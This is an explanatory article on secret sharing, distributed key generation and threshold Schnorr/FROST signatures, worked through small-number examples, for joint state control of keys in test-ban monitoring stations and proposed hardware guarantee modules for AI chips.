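# Threshold cryptography and secret sharing for joint state control of verification device keys

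## What are the keys of a verification device, and why would states hold them jointly?

A verification device is equipment that measures, reports or restricts an activity under an agreement between states. Examples include seismometers used to detect nuclear tests and a proposed security module that would sit beside an AI chip and record how the chip is used. These devices depend on cryptographic keys, which are secret numbers. Anyone who knows the right key can change what a device does or forge its reports.

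Threshold cryptography divides control of a key among several parties, so that a set number of them must act together to use it. Its oldest part, secret sharing, splits a secret into pieces, called shares, so that too few shares reveal nothing about the secret. If rival states each held a share of a verification device's key, no state could command the device alone.

### Two devices

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, and a commission in Vienna, the CTBTO, is responsible for setting up the network that would detect violations. CTBTO's *Public Key Infrastructure Replacement, Migration, and managed Support Services* (2026), a call for bids, lists 337 stations in the network. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), a set of slides, shows how a station protects its data. The instruments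 stand in a locked vault or building with an intrusion switch, and the station sends the state of the switch with its measurements. A security token at the station generates the station's keys, and every frame of data carries a digital signature. The CTBTO and the national data centres check the signatures, and the CTBTO leaves data with a failed signature out of its search for explosions. The treaty's secretariat can also order a calibration, a background measurement or a change of keys, and the station must authenticate each order.

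The second example is still mostly a design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting AI chips inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a small auxiliary computer, the guarantee processor, and calls the combination a flexHEG. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world, inspects the data and instructions that pass, and can issue signed statements about them. For example, it can state that a model took less than some agreed number of arithmetic operations to train, without giving the actual number. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device wipes its secrets, including the private key that signs its statements, and it may also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip.

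A test-ban station only reports, but a flexHEG could also refuse to run a forbidden computation. Its rules would be stored in firmware (the device's low-level program), which its controllers could replace as AI changes. Petrie and colleagues leave open who the controllers would be, from the chip's owner to a quorum of states (a set of states whose consent is enough).

### Key pairs, hashes and signatures

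In the older kind of cryptography, sender and receiver use the same secret key. Simmons (1990) points out in *How to (Really) Share a Secret* that the two must therefore trust each other completely, since either can do anything the other can. This makes such systems unsuitable for treaty verification, because an inspector who can check a report could also have written it, and a state accused of a violation will point this out.

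Public-key cryptography removes the problem by using a pair of numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner publishes. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. To sign a message, the owner first runs it through a hash function, which condenses a message of any length into a short number that changes completely if even one letter of the message changes. The owner then combines this number, called the hash, with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the message and the public key can recompute the hash and check the signature against it.

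In a small example of an RSA signature, the public key is the pair (33, 3), the private key is 7 and the hash of the message is 4. The signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33, and the remainder, 16, is the signature. A checker computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the hash. Anyone could factor 33 and work out the private key from its factors, so real systems use numbers of six hundred digits or more, which no one has published a practical way to factor. Other signature systems use different arithmetic. RSA can also keep messages secret, because anyone can encrypt a message with the public key but only the holder of the private key can read it.

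A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this message, but not who signed it or whether the message is true. The checker also needs to know that the public key belongs to a given station. A certificate is an authority's signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device. Whoever controls the authority's private key can therefore certify an impostor as a station.

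### Three keys and what a lone holder could do

**The command key** is the private key whose signature a device requires before it accepts an instruction, such as new firmware or a licence to keep running. The matching root public key is stored in the device at manufacture. In ordinary electronics the manufacturer holds the command key, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists preventing a chip's designer from abusing this power as an open problem.

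A state that alone held the command key for every flexHEG could sign permissive firmware for its own chips, such as a version that undercounts training runs but still certifies compliance. It could also sign firmware that throttles everyone else's chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could stop working unless it receives an update every three months or so. Under that rule, a sole keyholder could shut down the world's chips by withholding updates.

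The stakes are lower if the device only reports. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that updates can then be voluntary, because each report identifies the set of rules it refers to. A malicious command could still corrupt the reports or leak data, but a data centre would keep running if the device merely stopped reporting; stopping it would take malicious firmware. Commands to a monitoring station can also be misused. A state could, for example, start a calibration to prevent a clean recording at a particular time. Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, a case study of an environmental monitoring network among mutually distrusting states, consider an unauthorised order to generate a new key pair. Because the new key would have no certificate, the receiving data centre could not authenticate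 anything the station sent, and the data would be unusable until someone fixed the station on site.

**The device identity key** is the private key inside the device that signs its reports. No one, including the host state and the manufacturer, should ever know it. A host with a copy could disconnect the seismometer and send fake data showing no seismic activity, or certify a training run at a tenth of its true size. A rival with a copy could fabricate evidence of a violation. Even the suspicion that copies exist would let a state dismiss a true report of its violation as a forgery.

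Splitting this key among governments is awkward because a station that signs data around the clock cannot wait for several of them to approve each frame. In the network that Crawford and Chadwick studied, threshold signatures were considered for the stations but dropped for operational reasons. States can more easily share control over a device's certificate, and so decide jointly whether to vouch for the device.

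**The encryption key** protects the data that a device records or passes on. The guarantee processor of a flexHEG would encrypt data leaving the chip so that only the intended recipient, such as the owner, a regulator or another flexHEG, could read it. This data might include an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system, which a competitor would most want. A state that held the decryption key alone could read its rivals' secrets on the pretext of verification.

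This sort of failure leaves less margin for error than cheating on a limit. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a state evading rules on AI development must compromise a large number of chips, while stealing a powerful model may take only one. Joint control here would mean sealed records that a quorum can open, for instance after an accusation. The problem barely arises in Crawford and Chadwick's network, because every participating state can see its data.

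### Why not give the keys to someone trustworthy?

A device could do without a command key if its firmware were permanently fixed, but this would prevent anyone from repairing the rules as well as from loosening them. Petrie and Aarne see the difficulty of repair as a major drawback even of a more limited version of the idea, an irrevocable fallback ruleset, because any security hole found in it would stay open unless the users agreed to a patch.

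A neutral body could hold the key instead. The test-ban network works roughly this way, with the secretariat authorising commands, and that may well be enough for seismometers. Even so, Crawford and Chadwick report that no state in their network would let the organisation speak for it on whether the data were genuine or what they proved. For AI chips, the secretariat would hold something closer to an off switch for an industry, and Petrie and colleagues think it extremely difficult to find or create a body that all major powers would trust with that authority.

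Joint control requires less trust than control by a single party. Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n keyholders can use the key together, but no fewer can, so a state has to trust only that no k of the others will conspire against it. Petrie and Aarne propose a check of this kind for flexHEG updates, so that no single actor can impose excessive restrictions.

The strength of that assurance depends on who the other keyholders are. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of twenty proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) regards the objection to remote shutdown as more political than technical, because the authority to disable chips is geopolitical leverage that many states will refuse to live under. Spreading that authority over several jurisdictions weakens the objection but does not remove it, since a state whose rivals can form a quorum among themselves is hardly better off than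 a state with one rival in charge.

### Where the idea came from

The problem is decades older than AI chips, and much of the early work on it came from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory where the mathematician Gustavus Simmons worked on treaty verification. The laboratory began with the problem of forged data. A host state and a monitoring state both had to be able to trust the output of one instrument on the host's soil, though each assumed the other would cheat. Simmons's solution, published in 1988 in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* after nearly two decades of work at Sandia, chains together two or more separate authentication channels, at least one from each party. Each party need trust only the part it contributed, because a forgery is detectable unless all the parties collude, and everyone can read the data at all times. The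 abstract describes this as a complete technical solution, which holds only under the paper's assumption that cheating happens only in the data and not through tampering with the instrument.

Joint control over actions had a separate origin in k-of-n secret sharing, which George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently invented in the late 1970s. Simmons saw it as a natural extension of the two-man rule, under which no single person can gain access to a nuclear weapon. In *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, which he presented at a conference in 1988, he argued that real uses need more than a minimum number of participants. For example, a treaty might require two members of a Russian control team and two members of an American one to agree before some action could go ahead, and extra Americans could not replace a missing Russian.

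A year later, in *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, Simmons named multinational control of treaty actions as one of three areas that had created a need for richer forms of secret sharing, along with military command and banking. He included actions that only verify compliance, a category that covers commands to a monitoring device. The paper also showed how to distribute shares before they are needed, so that they remain useless, even when all are combined, until a superior authority releases one more piece of information. His main example was a missile battery with twelve officers, any two of whom could launch after the release. Neither paper describes a device in service under a treaty.

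### How things stand

When governments came to build the test-ban network in the 1990s, Sandia's advice was to use public-key signatures. Draelos, in *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, wanted them both on the data from stations and on the commands to them. Crawford and Chadwick's study picks up the story in 1999. They do not name their organisation, but its mix of atmospheric, underwater and underground sensors fits the test-ban network closely. It considered threshold cryptography for the authority that signs station certificates, and rejected it. Researchers had recently found attacks on some threshold schemes, including one by which a malicious participant could learn the whole private key. Nor was there a practical threshold version of DSS, the American signature standard that several member states preferred. (Cryptographers have since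 published practical threshold versions of its elliptic-curve successor.)

The organisation settled for an administrative procedure. A team at the station watches the generation of the key pair and sends in the public key under its own signatures; k of n officers at the centre must then approve the request before the authority issues a certificate. This works as joint control against a single dishonest officer, but the authority's signing key remains in one piece, so an intruder who took over the machine that holds it could in principle issue certificates without any approvals. If the key were split, no single machine would hold it. Crawford and Chadwick also mention a plan to require more than one person for each command to a station, which the organisation had not yet carried out when they wrote.

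Less is public about the present arrangements. The CTBTO's tender of April 2026 covers a new key infrastructure with hardware security modules (tamper-resistant computers that store keys and sign with them) and the transfer of certificates from UniCERT. UniCERT was a product of Baltimore Technologies, the supplier in Crawford and Chadwick's study, and this match strengthens the identification. Bidders get the technical terms only after they sign a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how many people must approve which actions. There is no public evidence of a split key anywhere in the network.

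Work on AI chips is further behind. Petrie and Aarne have published pseudocode for a k-of-n update check. They also mention a working flexHEG prototype, but it measures a chip's power consumption, which is far from a sealed guarantee processor controlled by several governments. They wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027. They roughly estimate that chips with built-in flexHEGs would replace older chips in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work, though add-on modules could come sooner.

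In an April 2026 review, Ansari classifies flexHEGs as still needing research and development. Ansari rates cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties one step lower, as speculative, and knows of no prototype. Open questions in the review include how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, and what a chip should do when a signatory doesn't reply. The diplomacy is no further along. In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues were still exploring, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, whether and how far the United States and China could cooperate on verification.

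## How can states share a private key that none of them has ever held whole?

### Adding up private numbers

Several parties can create a secret that none of them knows if each privately picks a random number and the secret is the sum. Ingemarsson and Simmons (1991), in *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes*, illustrate this with a vault that should open only when two controllers agree. When the lock is new, each controller keys in a random number of, say, six digits, which the other never sees. The lock adds the two numbers digit by digit, ignoring carries, and uses the result as its combination. The door then opens only if both controllers key in their numbers again. One controller acting alone has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right on the first try, no better than an outsider's. The method had been in use for several years when they wrote, and they mention that it could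 also control actions such as enabling a weapon or firing a missile.

Each state could pick a number at random and keep it private, with the sum of the numbers serving as the secret. In arithmetic modulo 17, only the remainder after division by 17 counts, so 20 becomes 3. If State 1 picks 4, State 2 picks 2 and State 3 picks 5, the secret is 11. If States 1 and 2 tell each other their numbers, they know that the two add up to 6, but State 3's number is still equally likely to be anything from 0 to 16, and so is the secret. No amount of computing power would help them. A state that picks its own number at random therefore doesn't need to care how the others pick theirs, as long as they do so without seeing its number.

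This only works if every state takes part. If one state loses its number or refuses to enter it, no one can recover the secret, so a single government could stop a treaty body from fixing an urgent security hole in its devices. The lock also receives the whole combination, so both controllers have to trust whoever built it.

### Any k of n

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, each possible group of five requires a lock that only the other six scientists can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

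Shamir replaced the locks with geometry. Two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point. To share a secret under a 2-of-3 rule, a party known as the dealer draws a line that starts at the secret and has a random slope, then gives each keyholder one point on it. Suppose the secret is 11 and the random slope is 5. Modulo 17, the line is

f(x) = 11 + 5x

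State 1 receives f(1) = 16. State 2 receives f(2) = 21, which is 4 modulo 17, and State 3 receives f(3) = 26, which is 9. The secret is f(0), which nobody receives.

Any two states can find f(0) by extending the line through their points back to zero. For States 1 and 3, school algebra gives

f(0) = (3/2) × f(1) − (1/2) × f(3)

Modulo 17, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18 leaves a remainder of 1. The factor 3/2 becomes 3 × 9 = 27, which reduces to 10, and −1/2 becomes −9, which reduces to 8. The multipliers 10 and 8 are the Lagrange coefficients. The two states compute 10 × 16 + 8 × 9 = 232, which leaves a remainder of 11. The coefficients depend only on which states take part, so they need not be secret. States 1 and 2 would use 2 and 16, States 2 and 3 would use 3 and 15, and both pairs would also get 11.

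State 1 learns nothing about the secret from its share of 16 alone. A secret of 0 with a slope of 16 would produce that share, as would a secret of 1 with a slope of 15, and so on. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and because the dealer chose the slope at random, none of them is more likely than another. If the scheme used ordinary arithmetic with positive whole numbers instead of remainders, State 1 could infer from its share that the secret was no larger than 16.

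For a higher threshold, the dealer uses a polynomial of higher degree. Three points determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1, a formula with powers of x up to k − 1. The modulus must be a prime larger than both the secret and the number of keyholders. For a modern signing key, the modulus has about 77 digits, and each share is no longer than the key. Shamir recommends n = 2k − 1 when both loss and theft are concerns. Under a 3-of-5 rule, for example, a fire could destroy two shares and the other three would still be enough to recover the key, while a spy who stole two shares would learn nothing about the key.

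### Where the key is still exposed

Shamir's scheme protects a key once it is split, but somebody has to hold the whole key before then. This party, called the dealer, chooses or receives the key, computes the shares and hands them out. No test can show afterwards that the dealer kept no copy. If a manufacturer or a treaty secretariat dealt the shares of a command key, the states would have to trust that body about as much as if it had kept the key.

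Rebuilding the key from its shares exposes it again. Shamir imagined a company whose executives carry magnetic cards, each with one share. A signing machine reads any three cards, rebuilds the company's key, signs a cheque and destroys the key. Shamir argued that the machine needs no protection against inspection because it stores no secrets between uses. This may be enough for colleagues in one company, but rival states would worry that a hidden change to the machine could copy the key while it was running. Whoever had the copy could then sign without the other cards. Threshold signatures avoid this exposure because a quorum can sign with its shares without bringing them together.

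A state can also gain by lying when shares are pooled. Suppose States 1 and 3 agree to recover the secret, but State 3 announces 10 instead of its true share, 9. The sum is then 10 × 16 + 8 × 10 = 240, which gives 2, a wrong answer. State 3 has heard State 1's share, so it can work out the correct answer, 11, by itself. Simmons wanted operators to be warned of wrong results in cases such as enabling a warhead, where they should learn of an error before the launch rather than when the missile reaches its target. With a private key, anyone can detect a wrong result by testing it against the public key. Correcting the error requires extra shares. In one design that Simmons describes, k + 2s keyholders recover the right secret as long as no more than s of them lie, so a 2-of-n rule would need four states to take part to withstand one liar.

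### Detecting false shares

A dishonest dealer can do more lasting damage than a dishonest keyholder. Suppose the dealer gives States 1 and 2 their correct shares, 16 and 4, but gives State 3 a false share, 10. States 1 and 2 would recover 11, States 1 and 3 would recover 2, and States 2 and 3 would recover 9. If 11 is the key the devices accept, only States 1 and 2 can command them. State 3 would believe it had an equal say until it tried to use its share, perhaps years later during a dispute. A dealer's signature on each share would stop keyholders from altering shares, but it wouldn't prevent this fraud because a dishonest dealer would sign the false share too.

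Verifiable secret sharing lets keyholders check their shares on receipt. In the first versions, the dealer and the keyholders had to exchange messages back and forth. *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Feldman, 1987) introduced a scheme in which the dealer publishes a few numbers once and every keyholder can do the check alone.

The check relies on powers, which are easy to compute but, with large numbers, very hard to undo. The powers of 8 modulo 103 run through 17 different values and then repeat, so their exponents follow the same arithmetic modulo 17 that the shares use. The dealer publishes the remainders of 8¹¹ and 8⁵, which are 23 and 14. These remainders are called commitments because they bind the dealer to one secret and one slope without the dealer publishing either number.

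State 3's share should be 11 + 5 × 3, but State 3 doesn't know the 11 or the 5. It can still check its share, because multiplying powers of 8 adds their exponents. This means 8 raised to State 3's share should leave the same remainder as 23 × 14³, which is 76. A share of 9 passes because 8⁹ leaves 76, and the false share of 10 fails because 8¹⁰ leaves 93. States 1 and 2 can run the same test on their own shares. If the keyholders later pool their shares, they can also test one another's, and would immediately detect the lie State 3 told above.

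The numbers in this example are small enough that anyone could list all 17 powers and look up the secret. Finding the exponent is called the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody has published a practical way to solve it on ordinary computers for numbers of realistic size. A large family of signature systems relies on this difficulty. In these systems the private key is an exponent and the public key is the corresponding power, so the dealer's first commitment, 23, is also the public key for the private key 11. Elliptic-curve systems do the same with points on a curve.

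The commitments weaken the original guarantee somewhat. A single Shamir share is useless even to someone with unlimited computing power, but Feldman's published numbers determine the secret, which is protected only by the difficulty of calculating it from them. A large quantum computer could do that calculation. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), the American standards agency's call for designs for this kind of cryptography, notes that elliptic-curve commitments can make a scheme vulnerable to quantum computers even when the key they refer to is for a quantum-resistant system. States that expect a device to stay in the field for decades would have to consider this when choosing their commitments.

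### Doing without a dealer

A dealer who passes Feldman's test still knows the key. In 1990, Ingemarsson and Simmons called a scheme autocratic if a trusted party picks the secret and hands out the shares, and democratic if every participant has an equal influence on the secret. Every scheme known at the time was autocratic except the unanimous one, but they observed that international applications usually have no party whom all sides trust. The only earlier work they knew of, by Catherine Meadows, relied mainly on a trusted black box instead of a trusted person, which leaves open who would build the box.

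Their protocol has two steps:

1. The participants set up a unanimous scheme, in which each contributes a private random number and the secret is the sum.
2. Each participant then acts as dealer for its own number only, and shares it among groups of the others that it trusts to act in its place.

A 2-of-3 rule for the numbers 4, 2 and 5 could work as follows. State 1 splits its 4 into two random parts, 9 and 12, which add up to 4 modulo 17, and gives 9 to State 2 and 12 to State 3. State 2 splits its 2 into 15 for State 1 and 4 for State 3. State 3 splits its 5 into 6 for State 1 and 16 for State 2. If State 3 is later absent, States 1 and 2 add their two parts of its number, 6 and 16, to get 5 modulo 17. They then add their own 4 and 2 to get the secret, 11. Neither state can recover the secret alone, because it has only one of the two parts of each missing number.

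This is attractive for states because each one decides who may stand in for it. A government might accept any three of the other members as its substitute, or any two from a shorter list of friendly states, or nobody, which would give it a veto. A group can recover the secret only if, for every state in the scheme, it includes either that state or substitutes that the state chose. Ingemarsson and Simmons argue that no state has to accept more risk than it would under a trusted dealer. A state willing to agree to a 2-of-3 rule has already accepted that the other two may act together without it.

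Jackson, Martin and O'Keefe (1997), in *Mutually Trusted Authority-Free Secret Sharing Schemes*, later proved that the protocol can produce any rule about who may recover a secret, and showed how to choose the private schemes to get a given rule. They also explained that a group can do without a dealer if the secret may be whatever the sum turns out to be. They doubt that any protocol can do without one if the secret is fixed in advance, unless the rule allows some member to recover it alone. A manufacturer's command key for devices already on the market is fixed in advance. The manufacturer could split it among governments, but would then be the dealer. States that want a key no one has ever held whole must create a new one and get its public half into the devices.

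Ingemarsson and Simmons acknowledged a gap in their protocol but left it to a later paper. A participant cannot gain more power than the others allowed it, but it can take power away from them without their knowledge. If State 3 handed out parts that didn't add up to its number, States 1 and 2 would believe they could act without it until they tried and failed.

### Distributed key generation

Pedersen (1991), in *A Threshold Cryptosystem without a Trusted Party*, closed the gap a year later by combining their protocol with Feldman-style checks. Methods descended from this one are called distributed key generation (DKG). Each state acts as a Shamir dealer for its own random number, and because all states use the same set of points, each can add up the shares it receives.

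Before they start, the states agree on the list of participants, the threshold and the arithmetic, which here means the numbers 17, 103 and 8. Pedersen's procedure then runs as follows:

1. Each state picks a random number and raises 8 to that power. State 1 picks 4 and gets 79, State 2 picks 2 and gets 64, and State 3 picks 5 and gets 14. These are their public parts. Each state first announces its public part in sealed form, such as a hash of it together with some random text, and opens the seal only when all the seals are in. Nobody can then tailor a number to those of the others.
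2. Everyone multiplies the public parts together. The product 79 × 64 × 14 leaves a remainder of 23 modulo 103, and this is the joint public key.
3. Each state picks a random slope, which turns its number into a line, and publishes a commitment to the slope. State 1's line is 4 + 3x, State 2's is 2 + 9x and State 3's is 5 + 10x.
4. Each state privately sends every other state the value of its line at that state's point, with a signature.
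5. Each state checks what it has received against the published commitments. If a value fails, the state publishes it with the sender's signature, and the procedure stops.
6. Each state adds up the values it received and its own. The total is its share, and the state signs the public key to confirm that it accepts the result.

These are the values, modulo 17:

| Line | Value for State 1 | Value for State 2 | Value for State 3 |
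|---|---|---|---|
| State 1: 4 + 3x | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| State 2: 2 + 9x | 11 | 3 | 12 |
| State 3: 5 + 10x | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Share (total) | 16 | 4 | 9 |

The totals are the same shares as before because the three lines add up to 11 + 22x, which is 11 + 5x modulo 17. The states have together created the line f(x) = 11 + 5x, but none of them knows its slope or where it starts, and nobody has computed the 11 at any point. The public key came from multiplying public numbers. A verification device needs only that key to check commands, whereas the vault's lock had to contain the whole combination.

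Pedersen proved that any k members who followed the procedure and accepted their shares can find the private key from those shares. He also showed that fewer than k members learn nothing useful from the published commitments, because they could have made equally convincing ones themselves from the public parts and their own shares. At the end of the procedure, an authentication centre certifies the public key only if every member has signed it. A factory making verification devices could likewise store a root public key only after checking each state's signature on it.

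### How a cheat can influence the key

Stopping at the first bad value is safe but impractical, because one state could keep sending bad values and prevent the others from ever generating a key. Many later versions of Pedersen's protocol therefore exclude whoever sent the bad value and continue with the remaining participants. *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (Gennaro, Jarecki and colleagues, 2007) showed that cheating participants can exploit these exclusions to influence which key is generated.

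Suppose State 1 wants the public key to be an even number, and the rules exclude any state that fails to answer a complaint. State 1 sends State 2 a bad value. By the time State 2 complains, all the public parts are known, so State 1 can work out both possible outcomes. If it answers the complaint with the correct value, it stays in and the public key is 23. If it doesn't answer, the others drop its contribution and the key becomes 64 × 14, which is 72 modulo 103, so State 1 stays silent. With two chances instead of one, it gets an even key about three times in four instead of half the time. In the published attack, two participants work together to the same effect, and one uses the other's complaint to get itself excluded. Each additional cheating participant who can drop out at will doubles the number of keys to choose from.

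Pedersen's original rule does not prevent a state from influencing the choice of key if the states start again after each failure. The last state to open its sealed commitment already knows what the public key would be, so it can make the run fail and hope the next one produces a key it prefers.

In the repair by Gennaro and colleagues, the states first share their numbers under a different kind of commitment, one that reveals nothing about the number even to someone with unlimited computing power. They settle all complaints and fix the list of valid contributions before any state reveals its public part. A state that dislikes the emerging key can no longer withdraw its number, because if it refuses to reveal its public part, the others pool their shares of that number and compute the public part themselves. The key is then uniformly random, though the protocol needs some extra communication.

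How much the bias matters depends on how the key is used. The cheat in the example influenced the public key but did not learn the private one. Gennaro and colleagues proved that Pedersen's protocol, despite the bias, is secure enough for a threshold version of Schnorr signatures, a common design based on discrete logarithms. The security proof is weaker, though, and a cautious designer would use larger numbers to compensate. Other systems have proofs that assume a perfectly random key, so the bias removes their guarantee even if no one knows of an actual attack. For a command key, the extra round of messages that removes the bias seems clearly worthwhile. States would create such a key rarely, perhaps once per generation of devices, so the round would add little work, and they would avoid an argument about whether a rival's influence on the key was harmless.

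Katz finds in *Round-Optimal Fully Secure Distributed Key Generation* that most recent protocols for discrete-logarithm keys still let a single corrupt party either bias the key or prevent its creation. Katz also proves that no protocol with only one round of messages can avoid bias, whatever the parties have prepared beforehand.

### What the states need before they start

DKG removes the trusted dealer, but it relies on several other things. One is a private channel between each pair of states, on which both can be sure who is at the other end. If State 1 could read the messages between States 2 and 3, it would see the 12 that State 2 sends and the 8 that State 3 sends. It already holds another point on each state's line, so it could reconstruct both lines and compute the private key alone. States can encrypt the messages, but first they need one another's genuine public keys. Brandão and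 Peralta likewise assume that all parties know who the participants are and have agreed on an identifier for each, such as a public key. This is probably the easy part for governments, because their delegations can exchange the keys in person.

The states also need a reliable broadcast, a way to publish a message so that everyone sees the same thing. Without it, State 3 could tell State 1 that its public part was 14 and tell State 2 that it was 9. States 1 and 2 would then compute different public keys, and each might think the other was lying. Computer networks need special protocols to prevent this, but delegations in one room could read the numbers aloud, or sign a complete record of the messages and compare copies. Broadcast also requires deadlines. Feldman assumes that every message arrives before the next round begins, but between governments somebody has to decide when a late message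 counts as a refusal.

Complaints need rules because other states may be unable to tell a bad value from a false accusation. Pedersen's signatures let a state prove that it received a bad value, since anyone can verify that the value fails the check and carries the sender's signature. Signatures can't settle a claim that a message never arrived, so the accused state usually publishes the value in question. If the complaint was honest, the accused was withholding a value it owed, and its number deserves no protection. If the complaint was malicious, the complaining state already had the value and learns nothing from its publication.

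The last requirement is a limit on the number of cheats. Pedersen assumes that n is at least 2k − 1, so that even if k − 1 participants cheat, there are k others left to finish creating the key and later use it. A 2-of-3 rule meets this condition and tolerates one cheat, and a 3-of-5 rule tolerates two. A 4-of-5 rule doesn't meet it, nor does any agreement between just two states. Such groups can still create a key secretly, but they have no guarantee that the process will finish. *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* proves the security of a variant for groups in which most members may cheat, and explains that researchers usually assume an honest majority because it makes a guaranteed result possible. For groups with an honest majority, *Adaptively Secure, Universally Composable Distributed Generation of Discrete-Logarithm Based Keys* presents a protocol that always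 delivers a key within three rounds.

A state is honest in this sense if it follows the protocol, which even hostile rivals may well do. The protocol requires each state to choose numbers at random, so a state whose chip produces predictable numbers can violate it without knowing it.

### When a state walks out

The consequences of a walkout depend on when it happens. If a state leaves before anyone has sent private values, it has no part of the key, and the others can start again without it. That choice is political, because the new key would give the absent state no say over the devices.

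Suppose instead that State 3 leaves after the states have exchanged their private values. States 1 and 2 hold the values 15 and 8 from State 3's line, so they can recover its number, 5. Under a protocol like that of Gennaro and colleagues, they can therefore finish without State 3, and the key is the same as if it had stayed.

States 1 and 2 might prefer to leave out State 3's contribution, but State 3 would still have a working share of the key after walking out. Without its contribution, the joint line is the sum of the other two, 6 + 12x. State 3 has already received 13 from State 1 and 12 from State 2, which add up to 8 modulo 17, the value of the new line at State 3's point. It could use this share with any one of the others. To exclude State 3 properly, States 1 and 2 have to throw away all their numbers and begin again. If a state leaves after the key has gone into service, other measures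 are needed to replace the remaining shares.

If too few states remain to finish, the process ends without a key. Brandão and Peralta accept designs that a dishonest participant can abort in this way, provided availability isn't critical and the key stays secret. They are particularly interested in identifiable abort, which lets the remaining parties prove who caused the failure. For a command key, an abort at this stage does limited harm, because no device depends on the key yet and the states can try again. In a two-state agreement, either side could keep aborting indefinitely, but it could have achieved the same result by refusing to sign the treaty.

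## How do states sign a command without putting the key back together?

### A signature made of sums

States 1, 2 and 3 now hold the shares 16, 4 and 9 of the private key 11. To make a threshold signature, each state in a quorum uses its own share to compute a partial result. The partial results add up to the signature that the whole key would produce.

Schnorr signatures are the easiest kind to split. To sign a message with a private key s, the owner picks a fresh random number r, called a nonce, and raises the base (8 in the running example) to the power r. The result is R. The owner then hashes R, the public key and the message together to get a number c, called the challenge, and computes

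z = r + c·s

The signature consists of R and z. To check it, a device raises the public key to the power c, multiplies the result by R, and compares that with 8 to the power z. The two match because multiplying powers of 8 adds their exponents. The nonce hides the key, since without it anyone could divide z by c and get s.

The formula splits because it only adds secret numbers together and multiplies them by public ones. The private key is already a weighted sum of shares. If States 1 and 3 sign, their Lagrange coefficients are 10 and 8, so State 1 contributes 10 × 16, which is 7 modulo 17, and State 3 contributes 8 × 9, which is 4. The nonce can be a sum too. Suppose State 1 picks 3 and State 3 picks 6. They publish 8³ and 8⁶, which leave 100 and 9 modulo 103, and the product of these, 76, is R. If the hash gives a challenge of 4, the states compute

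State 1: 3 + 4 × 7 = 31, which is 14 modulo 17

State 3: 6 + 4 × 4 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17

The partial signatures add up to 19, which is 2 modulo 17. Someone with the whole key, 11, and the nonce, 9, would get the same result, because 9 + 4 × 11 = 53, which is also 2 modulo 17. No one computed the key or the nonce to produce this signature. The device accepts the command because 8² and 76 × 23⁴ are both 64 modulo 103.

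Ed25519, a widely used system of the Schnorr type, puts a number with 76 digits in the place of 17.

### The two rounds of FROST

This simple method becomes unsafe when states sign several commands at once. Suppose State 1 has published its nonce commitments for commands A and B, and State 3 waits to see them before choosing its own nonces. State 3 can try different nonces, each of which changes R and therefore the challenge. State 1 answers command A with 14, as above. For command B, its nonce is 5 and the challenge is 6, so it answers 5 + 6 × 7 = 47, which is 13 modulo 17. The two answers add up to 10 modulo 17, which is what State 1 would have sent for a command with a nonce of 8 and a challenge of 10. If State 3 chose its nonces so that 10 is the correct challenge for a command C, it now has State 1's partial signature on C, a command State 1 has never seen.

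With numbers of realistic size, State 3 could not practically carry out the attack using only two commands. The attack becomes easier as more commands are in progress, and with about 250 open at once, an ordinary computer can carry it out. Governments would rarely have that many firmware updates pending, but a key used to renew licences for thousands of chips could easily have that many commands open.

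FROST, which Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published in 2020, prevents this forgery. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, give the full specification, also known as RFC 9591. A coordinator passes the messages around but never learns a secret, so a treaty secretariat or any of the states could do the job. The protocol runs as follows:

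1. **Commitment.** Each participating state picks two nonces, a hiding nonce and a binding nonce, and sends the coordinator the corresponding public values.
2. **Signing.** The coordinator sends every participant the command and the complete list of commitments. Each state checks that its own commitments are on the list. It then computes a binding factor for each participant by hashing the joint public key, the command, the whole list and that participant's number. A state's nonce for this signature is its hiding nonce plus its binding factor times its binding nonce. With that nonce it computes its partial signature as before, and then it deletes both nonces.
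3. **Combination.** The coordinator adds up the partial signatures and checks the total against the joint public key.

State 1's nonce of 3 could have come from a hiding nonce of 13, a binding nonce of 4 and a binding factor of 6, because 13 + 6 × 4 = 37, which is 3 modulo 17. If State 3 changes its own commitment, the binding factor changes unpredictably, and so does State 1's nonce. State 3 can therefore no longer hold State 1's contribution fixed while it searches for a convenient challenge.

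FROST can produce signatures that ordinary Ed25519 software accepts, so a verification device needs no special code to check them. Connolly and colleagues state that nobody can forge a signature even if the coordinator and up to k − 1 keyholders are corrupt, provided the shares were created securely.

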